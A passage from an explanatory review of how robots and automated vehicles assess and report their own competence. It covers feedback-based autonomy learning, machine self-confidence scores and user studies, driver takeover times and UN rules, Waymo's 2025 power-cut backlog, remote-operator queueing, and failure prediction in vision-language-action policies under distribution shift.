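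Basich and colleagues acknowledge this consequence. They chose the definition partly to avoid an arbitrary cutoff for how often a robot must succeed to count as competent. The definition also lets a robot respect limits whose reasons it can't detect. For instance, a person may forbid it to cross an icy pavement alone, even if its sensors can't recognise black ice.

Too much trust is more dangerous than too little. A supervisor who never overrides the robot could raise its competence to the unsupervised level even for doors it often damages, unless the domain model already includes the damage. The system assumes that the person will stop any action the robot can't perform and that the domain model is accurate wherever the person permits autonomy, so it can't detect when either assumption is wrong. It learns how much autonomy a person will accept, which matches what the robot can safely do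 only if the person judges the robot well.

### When the robot cannot see the reason for a refusal

A consistent person can also appear inconsistent to a robot. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and whose model doesn't distinguish between the two. A person who correctly approves only push doors seems to the robot to answer at random.

Suppose half the doors are push doors and half are pull doors. A robot that can't tell them apart estimates $p$ at 50% and asks at every door, at an average cost of 6.5. If it could tell them apart, it would open push doors under supervision at a cost of 2 and leave pull doors to the person at a cost of 8, for an average of 5. More feedback that lumps all doors together would not help, because 50% is already the correct average.

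*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses this apparent randomness as a sign that the robot's model lacks a feature. The method looks for a situation that the robot has met at least 30 times but in which it still can't confidently predict the response. It then picks the feature most strongly correlated with the responses from those that the robot can sense but doesn't use in planning. The robot trains a new predictor with that feature on 75% of its feedback and tests it on the other 25%. It keeps the feature if the accuracy improves enough.

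For example, a robot might get approval half the time at closed doors. After adding door size to its model, it might find that the person approves all the light doors and refuses all the heavy ones.

In a campus simulation, the robot's model at first included only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated person also considered visibility, door size, and whether a door needed pushing or pulling. Basich and colleagues made the search for these missing features harder by including misleading ones, such as door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building. They also made 5% of the feedback random.

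With random deliveries, the robot that could add features reached the best autonomy level in nearly 100% of situations, and it added only features that affected the person's decisions. A standard competence-aware system improved by only a few percentage points. When the delivery stayed the same, the standard system reached the best level in below 40% of the situations it visited, more than 40 points behind the other robot, and needed over 100 more feedback signals. Even the robot that could add features failed to discover that visibility mattered, because its route included only one crossing and it had no other to compare.

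The method can find a feature only if the robot already senses it. If the person judges a door by a sign the robot can't read, the robot may use the door's colour instead, which could mislead it in another building. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, a later paper by the same group, reports that a revised method also worked on a physical mobile robot.

The 2022 driving tests added simulated passengers with their own habits. A cautious one took over in snow, although snow had no effect on the simulated car. Another felt pressure from vehicles waiting behind. In the test of passing an obstacle, the car that could add features reached the best level of autonomy in all or nearly all of the situations it visited, after fewer than 50 signals. Without this ability, the car learned to leave much of the driving to the passenger. The car that could add features had learned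 the cautious passenger's preference, which was unrelated to how well the car drives in snow.

### Real drivers and changing operators

Basich and colleagues also analysed overrides by two safety drivers, who could brake or accelerate while supervising a real self-driving prototype. The researchers measured how strongly each of 11 features in the car's model correlated with three types of override. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, and some features correlated with overrides in opposite directions for the two drivers.

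Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone and that even experts struggle to list every feature that people use. The first conclusion fits the data, though two drivers are a small sample. The evidence for the second is weaker, because several features together might predict an override well even if none does alone. The analysis also didn't test whether learning from the overrides would have improved the car's choice of autonomy level.

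A robot may also work with several people who differ in skill. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) therefore include the operator's identity and condition in the model, along with shared circumstances such as how many other robots need help. They have in mind fleets of delivery vehicles that a small remote team supports.

In one example, a robot can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice. An expert operator can steer it across, but an apprentice would probably steer it into the water. Each is on duty half the time. The original system can't distinguish between the operators, so it estimates that human control on ice works about half the time and always chooses a safer, less valuable destination. The newer system goes to the valuable destination when the expert is on duty, and has the expert steer for only part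 of the trip.

This requires the robot to know who is on duty and what condition they are in. Mahmud and colleagues assume it can observe both, though tiredness is harder to observe than who is on the duty roster.

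## How can a robot tell people what it can and cannot do?

A robot can simulate a task before starting it, compare the simulated outcomes with the worst outcome its user would accept, and report the comparison in a short phrase. In user studies, people who saw such reports made somewhat better decisions about when to rely on the robot. Accurate reports could also improve the judgement of supervisors in competence-aware systems, which have no protection against supervisors who misjudge the robot.

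### Trusting a robot too much or too little

People who trust a robot too much send it into situations it can't handle, while people who trust it too little leave it idle or do work it could have done. In *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2017) surveyed what they call algorithmic assurances, the parts of a system that designers include specifically to prevent both problems by bringing users' trust into line with what the system can do. These assurances can therefore be as useful when they lower trust as when they raise it.

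A robot's accurate self-assessment is useful only if people understand it correctly. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* describes a cycle in which the robot assesses itself and communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot then estimates what the person intends and values.

### The five factors of machine self-confidence

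Machine self-confidence is a robot's stated estimate of its ability to do an assigned task, broken down by source of doubt. Hutchins and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, in a system where experts set the confidence values by hand. Factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC), which researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have developed since 2016, calculates them automatically. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) lists five factors. The examples in the table use a test problem from *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, in which a delivery truck has to avoid a motorcycle gang.

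| Factor | What it assesses | What could lower it for the truck | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the command | Whether the robot has turned the user's wishes into the right goals | An unclear instruction about how much risk to take | No |
| Quality of the world model | Whether the model's predictions match events | The gang moves in ways the model treats as improbable | Yes |
| Quality of the solver | Whether the planner finds good plans, given the model | Too little time to search a large road network | Yes |
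| Expected outcome | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard | Only one road leads to the destination | Yes |
| Past performance | How the robot did on similar tasks | The gang caught the truck on these roads before | No |

How well a robot understands a command is hard to score because its model may lack something the user cares about. If the truck's model does not include damage to the cargo, no adjustment of its goals will make it drive gently. The researchers know of no method that checks for such gaps. Records of past performance could supply some of the missing information. For example, if high fuel prices led the gang to wait in ambush instead of giving chase, the change might show up in another truck's records.

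The factors also depend on each other. In one simulation, the truck's expected-outcome score was −1, the lowest possible, on a map with several escape routes. The score was correct, but it was low because the planner had stopped too early, not because the map was difficult. A user who saw only the outcome score might cancel the delivery when the truck just needed more planning time.

### Scoring the expected outcome

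The robot simulates the task many times and records the return of each run, which is its total reward minus penalties. The user sets a minimum acceptable return $z^*$. If $z_i$ is the return of run $i$, the score compares the average surplus $U$ with the average shortfall $L$:

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, z_i - z^*), \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\, z^* - z_i), \qquad \text{outcome score} = \frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

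The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does.

Suppose ten simulated deliveries return 80, 70, 70, 60, 60, 50, 40, 30, −20 and −40, and the user's minimum is 20. Eight runs exceed the minimum by a total of 300, so $U = 30$. The other two fall short by 40 and 60, so $L = 10$. The score is 20/40, or 0.5. If the user raises the minimum to 40, the total surplus and shortfall are both 150, and the score drops to 0.

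The score reflects how severe failures are as well as how often they happen, so it is not a probability of success. With the minimum at 20, eight of the ten runs are acceptable. If the worst run returned −240 instead of −40, eight would still be acceptable, but the score would fall from 0.5 to 0. Accounting for severity is useful, but it makes the score easy to misread once a robot puts it into words.

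In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) translated a robot's self-assessment scores into five labels from "very bad" to "very good". They defined "fair", which covers scores from −0.25 to 0.25, as an equal chance of exceeding or missing expectations. In their navigation game, a robot that reached the goal in 30 moves would get a total reward of about 70, and one that fell into a crater after 15 would get about −115. If these were the only two outcomes, a score of 0 would correspond to success in about 62% of runs, not 50%. Scoring only the share of acceptable runs would avoid this mismatch, but it would ignore how bad the failures are.

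### Scoring the solver

Solver quality measures how the robot's planner compares with a trusted planner, which may be too slow for everyday use. Israelsen and colleagues compare the returns the two planners achieve over many simulated runs. If these returns have means $\mu_C$ (the robot's planner) and $\mu_T$ (the trusted one), and standard deviations $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_T$, the Hellinger distance $H$ measures how little the two distributions overlap:

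$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_C\sigma_T}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2}}\; \exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_C-\mu_T)^2}{4(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2)}\right)$$

This distance doesn't show which planner is better or whether the difference is large for this kind of task. The score therefore adds a sign and compares the gap between the means with the full range of returns in the training data, from $r_L$ to $r_H$:

$$M = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_T)\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L}}\; H, \qquad \text{solver quality} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}$$

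A score of 1 means the planners are equally good, and lower scores mean the robot's planner is worse. (*A Good Bot* reverses the subtraction and divides $M$ by 5, but the form above fits its explanation of the scale.) For example, if the robot's planner averages 40 and the trusted planner averages 60, both with a standard deviation of 20, and returns span 400 points, the score is about 0.81.

In simulations, planners that searched six to ten moves ahead did about equally well on a road network with 13 junctions. On a network with 45 junctions, planners that searched seven or ten moves ahead did much worse than one that searched 25. The score can therefore show that a planner that works well on small maps is not good enough for a larger one.

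Because running the trusted planner on every new map would defeat the purpose, the researchers ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained a model to predict the planner's returns on others. The solver score therefore depends on that model, which may be inaccurate for a map unlike those 341 networks.

### Reassessing when events depart from the forecast

A robot's report can become out of date after the task starts, for instance if rubble falls across the route. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a later version of the test for when to reassess, which avoids repeating the simulations at every step.

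Before starting a task, the robot simulates it, stores the predicted state for each moment and reports an expected-outcome score. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction by calculating a surprise index, the total probability of all results less likely than the observed one. The index is near 1 for an expected observation and near 0 for a very surprising one. The robot calculates it for each variable the designer chose to monitor, such as its position along and across a corridor, and takes the lowest value as its model-quality score. If that score falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state and reports a new outcome score.

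Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 5 metres along the corridor, with a standard deviation of half a metre, but the robot is only at 4 metres. For a normal distribution, the index is about 0.05, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the robot would reassess. In their 2023 version, Conlon and colleagues gave each variable its own threshold.

A higher threshold catches more changes but triggers more needless reassessments. At a threshold of 0.05, each monitored variable would trigger a reassessment in about 5% of checks even if the model were perfect. With three independent variables, the robot would reassess at about 14% of checks. Conlon and colleagues tested several thresholds in simulated and real navigation to see how the threshold affected accuracy and computation.

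The new assessment can also be wrong, because the robot runs it with the same world model. If a push has moved the robot off course, rerunning the forecast from its true position corrects the error. But if a wheel is damaged and the model doesn't account for the damage, the robot will detect that it isn't moving as predicted but may keep forecasting success until something updates the model.

### Do people make better decisions with these reports?

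*A Good Bot* describes an online study in which 255 people supervised the doughnut truck. For each map, they authorised or cancelled the delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries and received a small penalty for cancelling or a large one if the gang caught the truck. People who saw both the outcome and solver scores, expressed in words, completed more deliveries on average than people in the other groups, including those who saw neither.

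These people also reported slightly more trust in the truck. The researchers see the small increase as a sign of realistic expectations, because the deliveries were difficult, but it could equally mean that the reports had little effect on trust. To show that trust followed the truck's competence, a study would need to find that trust rose on easy maps and fell on hard ones.

In the 2022 navigation study, 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a dark grid where they could see obstacles only near the robot. During the task, they could switch between letting the robot drive and steering it themselves, or they could abort. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris could throw the robot off course when it was driving itself. Before some tasks, the robot displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

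The robot failed less often when it gave reports based on its simulations than when it gave none. The reported test statistic and the 904 tasks in the comparison imply a Cramér's V of about 0.15, a small effect on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Conlon and colleagues report 0.22 and call the effect moderate. Their test also treats several tasks by the same person as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. People aborted tasks more often when they saw reports, so some of the avoided failures may have become aborted tasks.

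People drove the robot manually more often when it reported low confidence, but their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed. They rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher when it reported its confidence, though neither difference was statistically significant.

The robot's actual driving had a much larger effect on trust. Participants whose robot followed its plan rated its reliability and capability about one standard deviation higher, on average, than those whose robot chose a random move about half the time. Trust followed competence in this study, mainly because people could watch the robot. Reports may matter more when a person has to decide before seeing the robot work.

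Later in 2022, the same researchers published a follow-up, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, which had similar findings, according to *A Good Bot*. Their 2024 work on event-triggered reports included a human supervisor only in a small demonstration, so it is weak evidence that updates during a task improve decisions.

### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded work on machine-learning systems that estimate their own competence and express it in terms people can understand. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) asked research teams for ways to measure four properties of these estimates:

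- **Coverage:** whether the system accounts for everything that affects its competence.
- **Correctness:** whether it knows the effect of each influence.
- **Fidelity:** whether it predicts its level of competence accurately.
- **Reliability:** whether it maintains the level it states.

The programme evaluated systems that did not use the estimates to improve their own performance, which helps separate how good a robot's report is from how well the robot performs.

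*A Good Bot* mainly reports results on fidelity. It compares forecasts with task outcomes using the Brier score, where lower is better. If a truck succeeds in 70% of deliveries and always forecasts a 70% chance of success, its Brier score is 0.21. If it always forecasts 95%, the score rises to about 0.27. The score measures the accuracy of the forecasts rather than competence at the task, so a robot that always fails and always predicts failure would get a perfect score of 0.

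According to *A Good Bot*, Acharya and colleagues showed in 2022 and 2023 that learned world models could produce calibrated long-range forecasts of success in several noisy environments. Coverage is harder to demonstrate, because a robot can detect only the kinds of problem its designers prepared it to look for. None of the four properties measures whether people make better decisions with the reports.

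### Is a confident but wrong report worse than none?

A wrong report can do more harm than no report if it leads a cautious person to rely on the robot. It can also make people trust the robot too little later. Conlon and colleagues cite earlier research in which unexpected failures made people less willing to use a robot again, even for tasks it could do.

There is little evidence on this objection. The 155-person study included robots that picked one of the five labels at random, but Conlon and colleagues excluded those robots when testing whether reports improved outcomes and trust. The follow-up also compared calculated reports with random ones. Even a clear result would not settle the matter, because random labels are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic, and people may learn to ignore them. People would find it harder to distrust a robot that is usually right but overconfident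 in rare, dangerous situations.

The navigation study may have accidentally included overconfident reports. According to its description, the calculated reports came from simulating the robot's intended plan, even though some robots made random moves about half the time. Reports from those robots would have overstated their competence. The published comparison appears to combine them with reports from competent robots, so readers can't tell whether the overconfident reports misled anyone.

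The stakes in the game were also unrealistic. Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot failed and 3 if they aborted, so letting the robot drive was better than aborting whenever it had more than a 40% chance of success. In a real search-and-rescue mission, losing the robot could be far worse than calling it back, so an overconfident report would do more damage.

In FaMSeC, a low score for the world model or the solver is a reason to doubt a high outcome score. But the scores rely largely on the robot's own account of the task, so one error can make several of them too high. The user studies used fixed phrases, whereas a robot that wrote its own explanations with a language model could make a wrong assessment more persuasive. Similarly, one judge in Navasardyan and colleagues' 2026 tests described an apple as clearly visible in a bowl, although the apple had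 never reached it.

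## Does handing control to a human work?

Handing over to a person works only if someone is free to respond and has enough time to understand the situation. In experiments, drivers typically take over within about three seconds of a warning, though fast takeovers can be rough. With driverless cars that rely on remote staff, many cars can need help at once, as Waymo's taxis did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

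### How long do drivers take to respond?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times under different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

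The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues argue that take-over time partly reflects motivation, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. The table shows how average take-over times changed when researchers varied one condition.

| Condition | Change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
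| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Any warning, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

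The overall average is probably too low for a driver whose car has not asked for help in months. Most of the studies tested the same people several times, and practice made them faster. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers face no real danger and may react more slowly than they would on a road.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

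A low average take-over time is a poor design target because take-over time measures when a driver first acts, not whether the action is sensible. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a demanding mental task responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers with more time generally take over later but perform better.

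Earlier reviews tried to estimate how much time drivers need to take over. Radlmayr and Bengler concluded in 2015 that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues suggested in 2017 that ten seconds seemed adequate. In a third review, by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers given seven seconds took an average of 3.04 seconds to act, leaving about four seconds to complete the manoeuvre. By these estimates, the seven-second warnings from Kuhn's disengagement monitor would be barely long enough for a distracted driver.

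Zhang and colleagues don't recommend a safe minimum takeover time, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average. Studies with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers, but a few dozen volunteers in a simulator are unlikely to include the rare driver who has fallen asleep.

### What the car must do if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157, published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else, and sets out what happens when the car prompts the driver to take over. The version amended in 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

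| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with sound or vibration, stops any entertainment on its built-in screens and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger, including vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop if the driver has not taken over |

The last step is a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car switches on its hazard lights and heads for the safest stopping place it can reach. If it can't change lanes safely, it stops in its own lane. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², and it must not drive off again without input from the driver. After a severe failure, it can begin the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

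Ten seconds is more than three times the average take-over time and matches the longer of the two recommendations above, but the car still has to detect trouble early. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. To be able to stop before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, a car that kept its speed during the ten seconds would have to request a take-over more than 500 metres ahead.

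An unexpected obstacle may leave the driver much less time to respond, and warnings can come very late, as with the driving policies that Jeon and colleagues examined. The system therefore has to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, even if it has already asked the driver to take over.

The car also has to check that the driver is able to respond. It needs at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them, it must warn the driver at once and, if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, ask the driver to take over. A system that took the full time allowed for each step and then waited ten seconds after asking would begin to stop about 55 seconds after the driver's last signs of alertness. The car can turn off a film on its own screen but can't make the driver put down a phone.

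### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems, including driverless cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have audited safety procedures and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road.

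Draft Regulation 185, one of the rules that UN News expected to take effect in about a month, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Governments have six months from 30 July to object, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026). The regulation then becomes law for the countries that apply it unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. The ten-second rule described above comes from the 2023 text of Regulation 157, which the Council of the EU listed among the regulations the forum might amend in June.

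The new UN rules for automated driving distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the automotive software company AUTOCRYPT. A system that needs a person must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must put itself in a lower-risk state. The engineering body SAE argued that systems without a human fallback should not have a lower standard, in a comment on the rules' guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). It said both types should aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it.

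The forum's session notes, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, describe rules that rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach could suit handovers, since the time a driver needs depends on the situation. The outcome then also depends on how well regulators can judge the manufacturer's evidence.

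### Asking someone who is not in the car

A driver in the seat takes over the steering and brakes, but a remote assistant may only answer a question, such as whether a junction is clear, and leave the driving to the car. Some companies also let remote staff control vehicles directly. iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* reports that operators around the world use remote access to varying degrees.

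Answering a car's question is less urgent than taking the wheel if the car can wait safely, so one remote assistant can help many cars in turn. But a car waiting in a junction blocks everyone behind it, so a slow answer can cause trouble even if the car does nothing dangerous.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

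Waymo did not immediately explain why the cars had stayed there so long. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected a loss of mobile service, which would have cut the cars off from remote staff. On 23 December, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave a different explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, and a surge of these confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo acknowledged that slow responses had in some cases added to congestion. The statement does not mention mobile service, so it doesn't rule out connection problems.

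The cars' designers had anticipated dark traffic signals, and the cars often followed their rule for them successfully. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. The checks were manageable for a small fleet but became a problem when many cars met dark signals at once.

As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service in the area, had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet so that cars would receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency procedures. The update should reduce requests by leaving more decisions to the software in unusual conditions. Waymo's statement included no test results showing how safely the software handles them, and no figures for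 requests, staff or waiting times, which would show how far demand exceeded capacity.

More staff might not have cleared the streets quickly. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cause a surge of requests and cut the connection to the people who answer them.

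### How a queue forms

An invented example shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. The average number of staff kept busy is

$$\text{staff kept busy} = \frac{\text{number of cars} \times \text{time per answer}}{\text{time between requests from one car}}$$

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. This keeps about four people busy:

$$\frac{1000 \times 30}{7200} \approx 4.2$$

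The company needs a few more than that, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. If cars ask for help independently and answer times vary randomly around 30 seconds, about 62% of requests would have to wait with five staff, compared with about 1% with ten. Ten people would therefore seem enough on an ordinary day.

Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask again five minutes after its last answer. Keeping up would take at least 100 people:

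$$\frac{1000 \times 30}{300} = 100$$

At 30 seconds per answer, ten people can answer only 20 requests a minute. Cars in the queue don't make new requests, so the queue levels off at about 900 cars, with about 100 still driving. Each car then waits about 45 minutes for an answer. If the unusual conditions also make the questions harder, the wait is longer.

Normal staffing levels are based on cars needing help independently, so they are too low when a power cut affects all the cars at once. One remedy is for an operator to give one answer that applies to many cars, such as confirming that all the signals in a district are out. Waymo's plan to send information about power cuts to the whole fleet could have a similar effect.

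Cars could also account for the queue when deciding whether to ask. In the earlier delivery-robot example, if a long queue raised the cost of a request from 5 dollars to 50, the robot would ask only when the chance of failure exceeded 25%, instead of 2.5%. Failure could do far more harm in a car carrying passengers, and stopping somewhere safe may be better than either asking or continuing.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

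*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. It estimates this number by dividing the time a robot stays active after receiving attention by the time that attention takes. In the queue example, the fan-out is about 240 on an ordinary day and 10 during the power cut. So if a company reports one assistant for every 100 cars, that ratio describes its staffing on an average day but not its capacity in an emergency.

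The estimate is also optimistic because it leaves out the time robots spend waiting for the operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time drones spend in a queue and the time before their operator notices they need attention. A good monitor can shorten the second delay by drawing attention to the right robot, but only if the operator still takes its alarms seriously.

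### What false alarms do to attention

People respond less often to alarms that are usually wrong. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The others tended to respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

This could undo much of a monitor's benefit. In the delivery-robot example, 40% of the alarms were true. If operators matched that rate by answering a random 40% of alarms, they would prevent only about 13 failures per 1,000 runs instead of 32, and the total cost would rise from 4,000 dollars to about 7,600. Operators who can look through the robot's camera before deciding should do better than random choice, but each look takes time and lengthens the queue for other robots.

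False alarms can also affect how people behave when there is no alarm. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), participants did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that raised many false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one that missed many failures. False alarms made participants less willing to act on an alarm and less willing to trust the aid when it was silent, while misses appeared to reduce only their trust in the aid when it was silent. Lowering a monitor's threshold to catch a few more failures may therefore reduce how many failures operators respond to.

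## How much does self-assessment degrade in unfamiliar conditions?

Self-assessment usually gets worse in unfamiliar conditions. The drop can be small, or large enough that a monitor scores below a rule that always predicts failure. Its size depends on what has changed and how much of that change was covered in the monitor's training. The problem predates VLAs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) cites *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) for the early finding that a model's uncertainty estimates can degrade when the data shift.

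### What can change

| What changes | Example | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Clutter, dim light or a moved camera | Several, mostly in simulation |
| Task | A new object to pick up | Several, in simulation and on real arms |
| The robot's body or policy | Damaged steering, or a different policy | A few, in simulation |
| People's responses | A supervisor who overrides more often | Mainly with simulated people |

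A change in appearance alters the monitor's input even when the robot can still do the task. A new task changes which movements lead to success. A change in the robot's body or policy can be harder to notice, because the scene may look familiar while the robot behaves differently. A monitor trained on disengagements partly learns when particular safety drivers get nervous, so its training labels go out of date when people's responses change.

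Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on policies it wasn't trained on by moving it between π0 and OpenVLA without retraining it. They could do this because ReAP uses camera images and proposed movements instead of a policy's hidden states. On π0, its combined score for accuracy and earliness was 0.746 after training on OpenVLA, compared with 0.780 after training on π0. On OpenVLA, it scored 0.629 after training on π0, compared with 0.701 after training on OpenVLA. A useless monitor scores 0.5, so ReAP lost about an eighth of its advantage on π0 and over a third on OpenVLA.

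The clearest example of a changed body is Cao and colleagues' simulated wheeled robot, which kept predicting success long after they had damaged its steering. Basich and colleagues studied changing human responses by simulating a person who grew more consistent, but that person's responses stabilized within four trips. Some features correlated positively with overrides for one of their two real safety drivers and negatively for the other, so a model trained on one driver could wrongly predict when the other would override the car.

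### Covering part of the camera image

Mahato and Ren tested whether OpenVLA's hidden states can be used to predict failure when the camera image changes. They ran the policy 20 times on each of five simulated LIBERO tasks in every condition. In one condition, a black rectangle covered part of the image. The simulated objects and physics stayed the same, but success fell from 57 of 100 runs to 17.

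Mahato and Ren recorded the activity of one layer at each step. Using the runs with covered images, they trained a linear probe to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from much earlier steps and steps from successful runs. They tested whether the probe ranked the last 15 steps before each failure above the other steps of the failed runs. They then applied the same probe, without retraining, to runs with camera jitter, which moved the image within the frame and left black edges.

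The probe was compared with two simpler scores. The first measures how far the layer's activity lies along the direction from the average successful run to the average failed run. The second measures how much the policy's movements differ when small random changes are made to the image. The table gives AUROCs for layer 16.

| Score | Covered image | Camera jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.689 |
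| Average difference | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Disagreement between movements | 0.496 | – |

The average difference hardly changed between the two conditions, but the probe lost most of its lead. Much of what the probe had learned was therefore specific to the covered images or to the particular runs. Its score on covered images also varied by layer, from 0.952 at layer 8 to 0.801 at layer 10. Mahato and Ren did not test the other 29 layers.

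Another test changed the image's colours, but none of the 100 runs failed, so there were no failures to predict. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures in normal conditions, which is a reason to treat the success counts with some caution.

### Why the 0.972 is weak evidence of prediction

The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so each test run began with the objects exactly where they had been in a training run, and with the same kind of rectangle over the image. If the policy behaved similarly in both runs, it would fail at about the same point. The probe could then score well by recognising that moment from training, even if it had learned nothing about failure in general. Keeping each run entirely in one set does not solve this problem when one run is nearly a copy of another. The jitter runs shared these starting states too, so even 0.689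 may be too high.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. Counting 16 steps as close to failure in each of the 83 failed runs would give about 1,300 steps, but neighbouring steps are so alike that they amount to little more than 83 independent examples.

Some of the score may come from detecting failures already under way instead of predicting them. One rule dates a failure to the moment when the robot has made almost no progress towards its target for 25 steps. The 15 steps before that moment all fall within the stall, so a probe that recognises a stalled arm gets credit for predicting the failure. Nobody checked the automatic failure times by hand. Mahato and Ren claim only that, in retrospect, the hidden states contain information about the failures, and say their test does not establish prediction on independent runs.

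### Warnings when nothing has changed

Mahato and Ren also turned the probe's score into an alarm and ran it in normal conditions. It produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, while alarms based on the other layers and the average-difference score produced between 3.97 and 6.05. The policy often fails in normal conditions too, so some of these warnings may have been right. But if 43% of these runs failed, one correct warning per failure would average only 0.43 per run.

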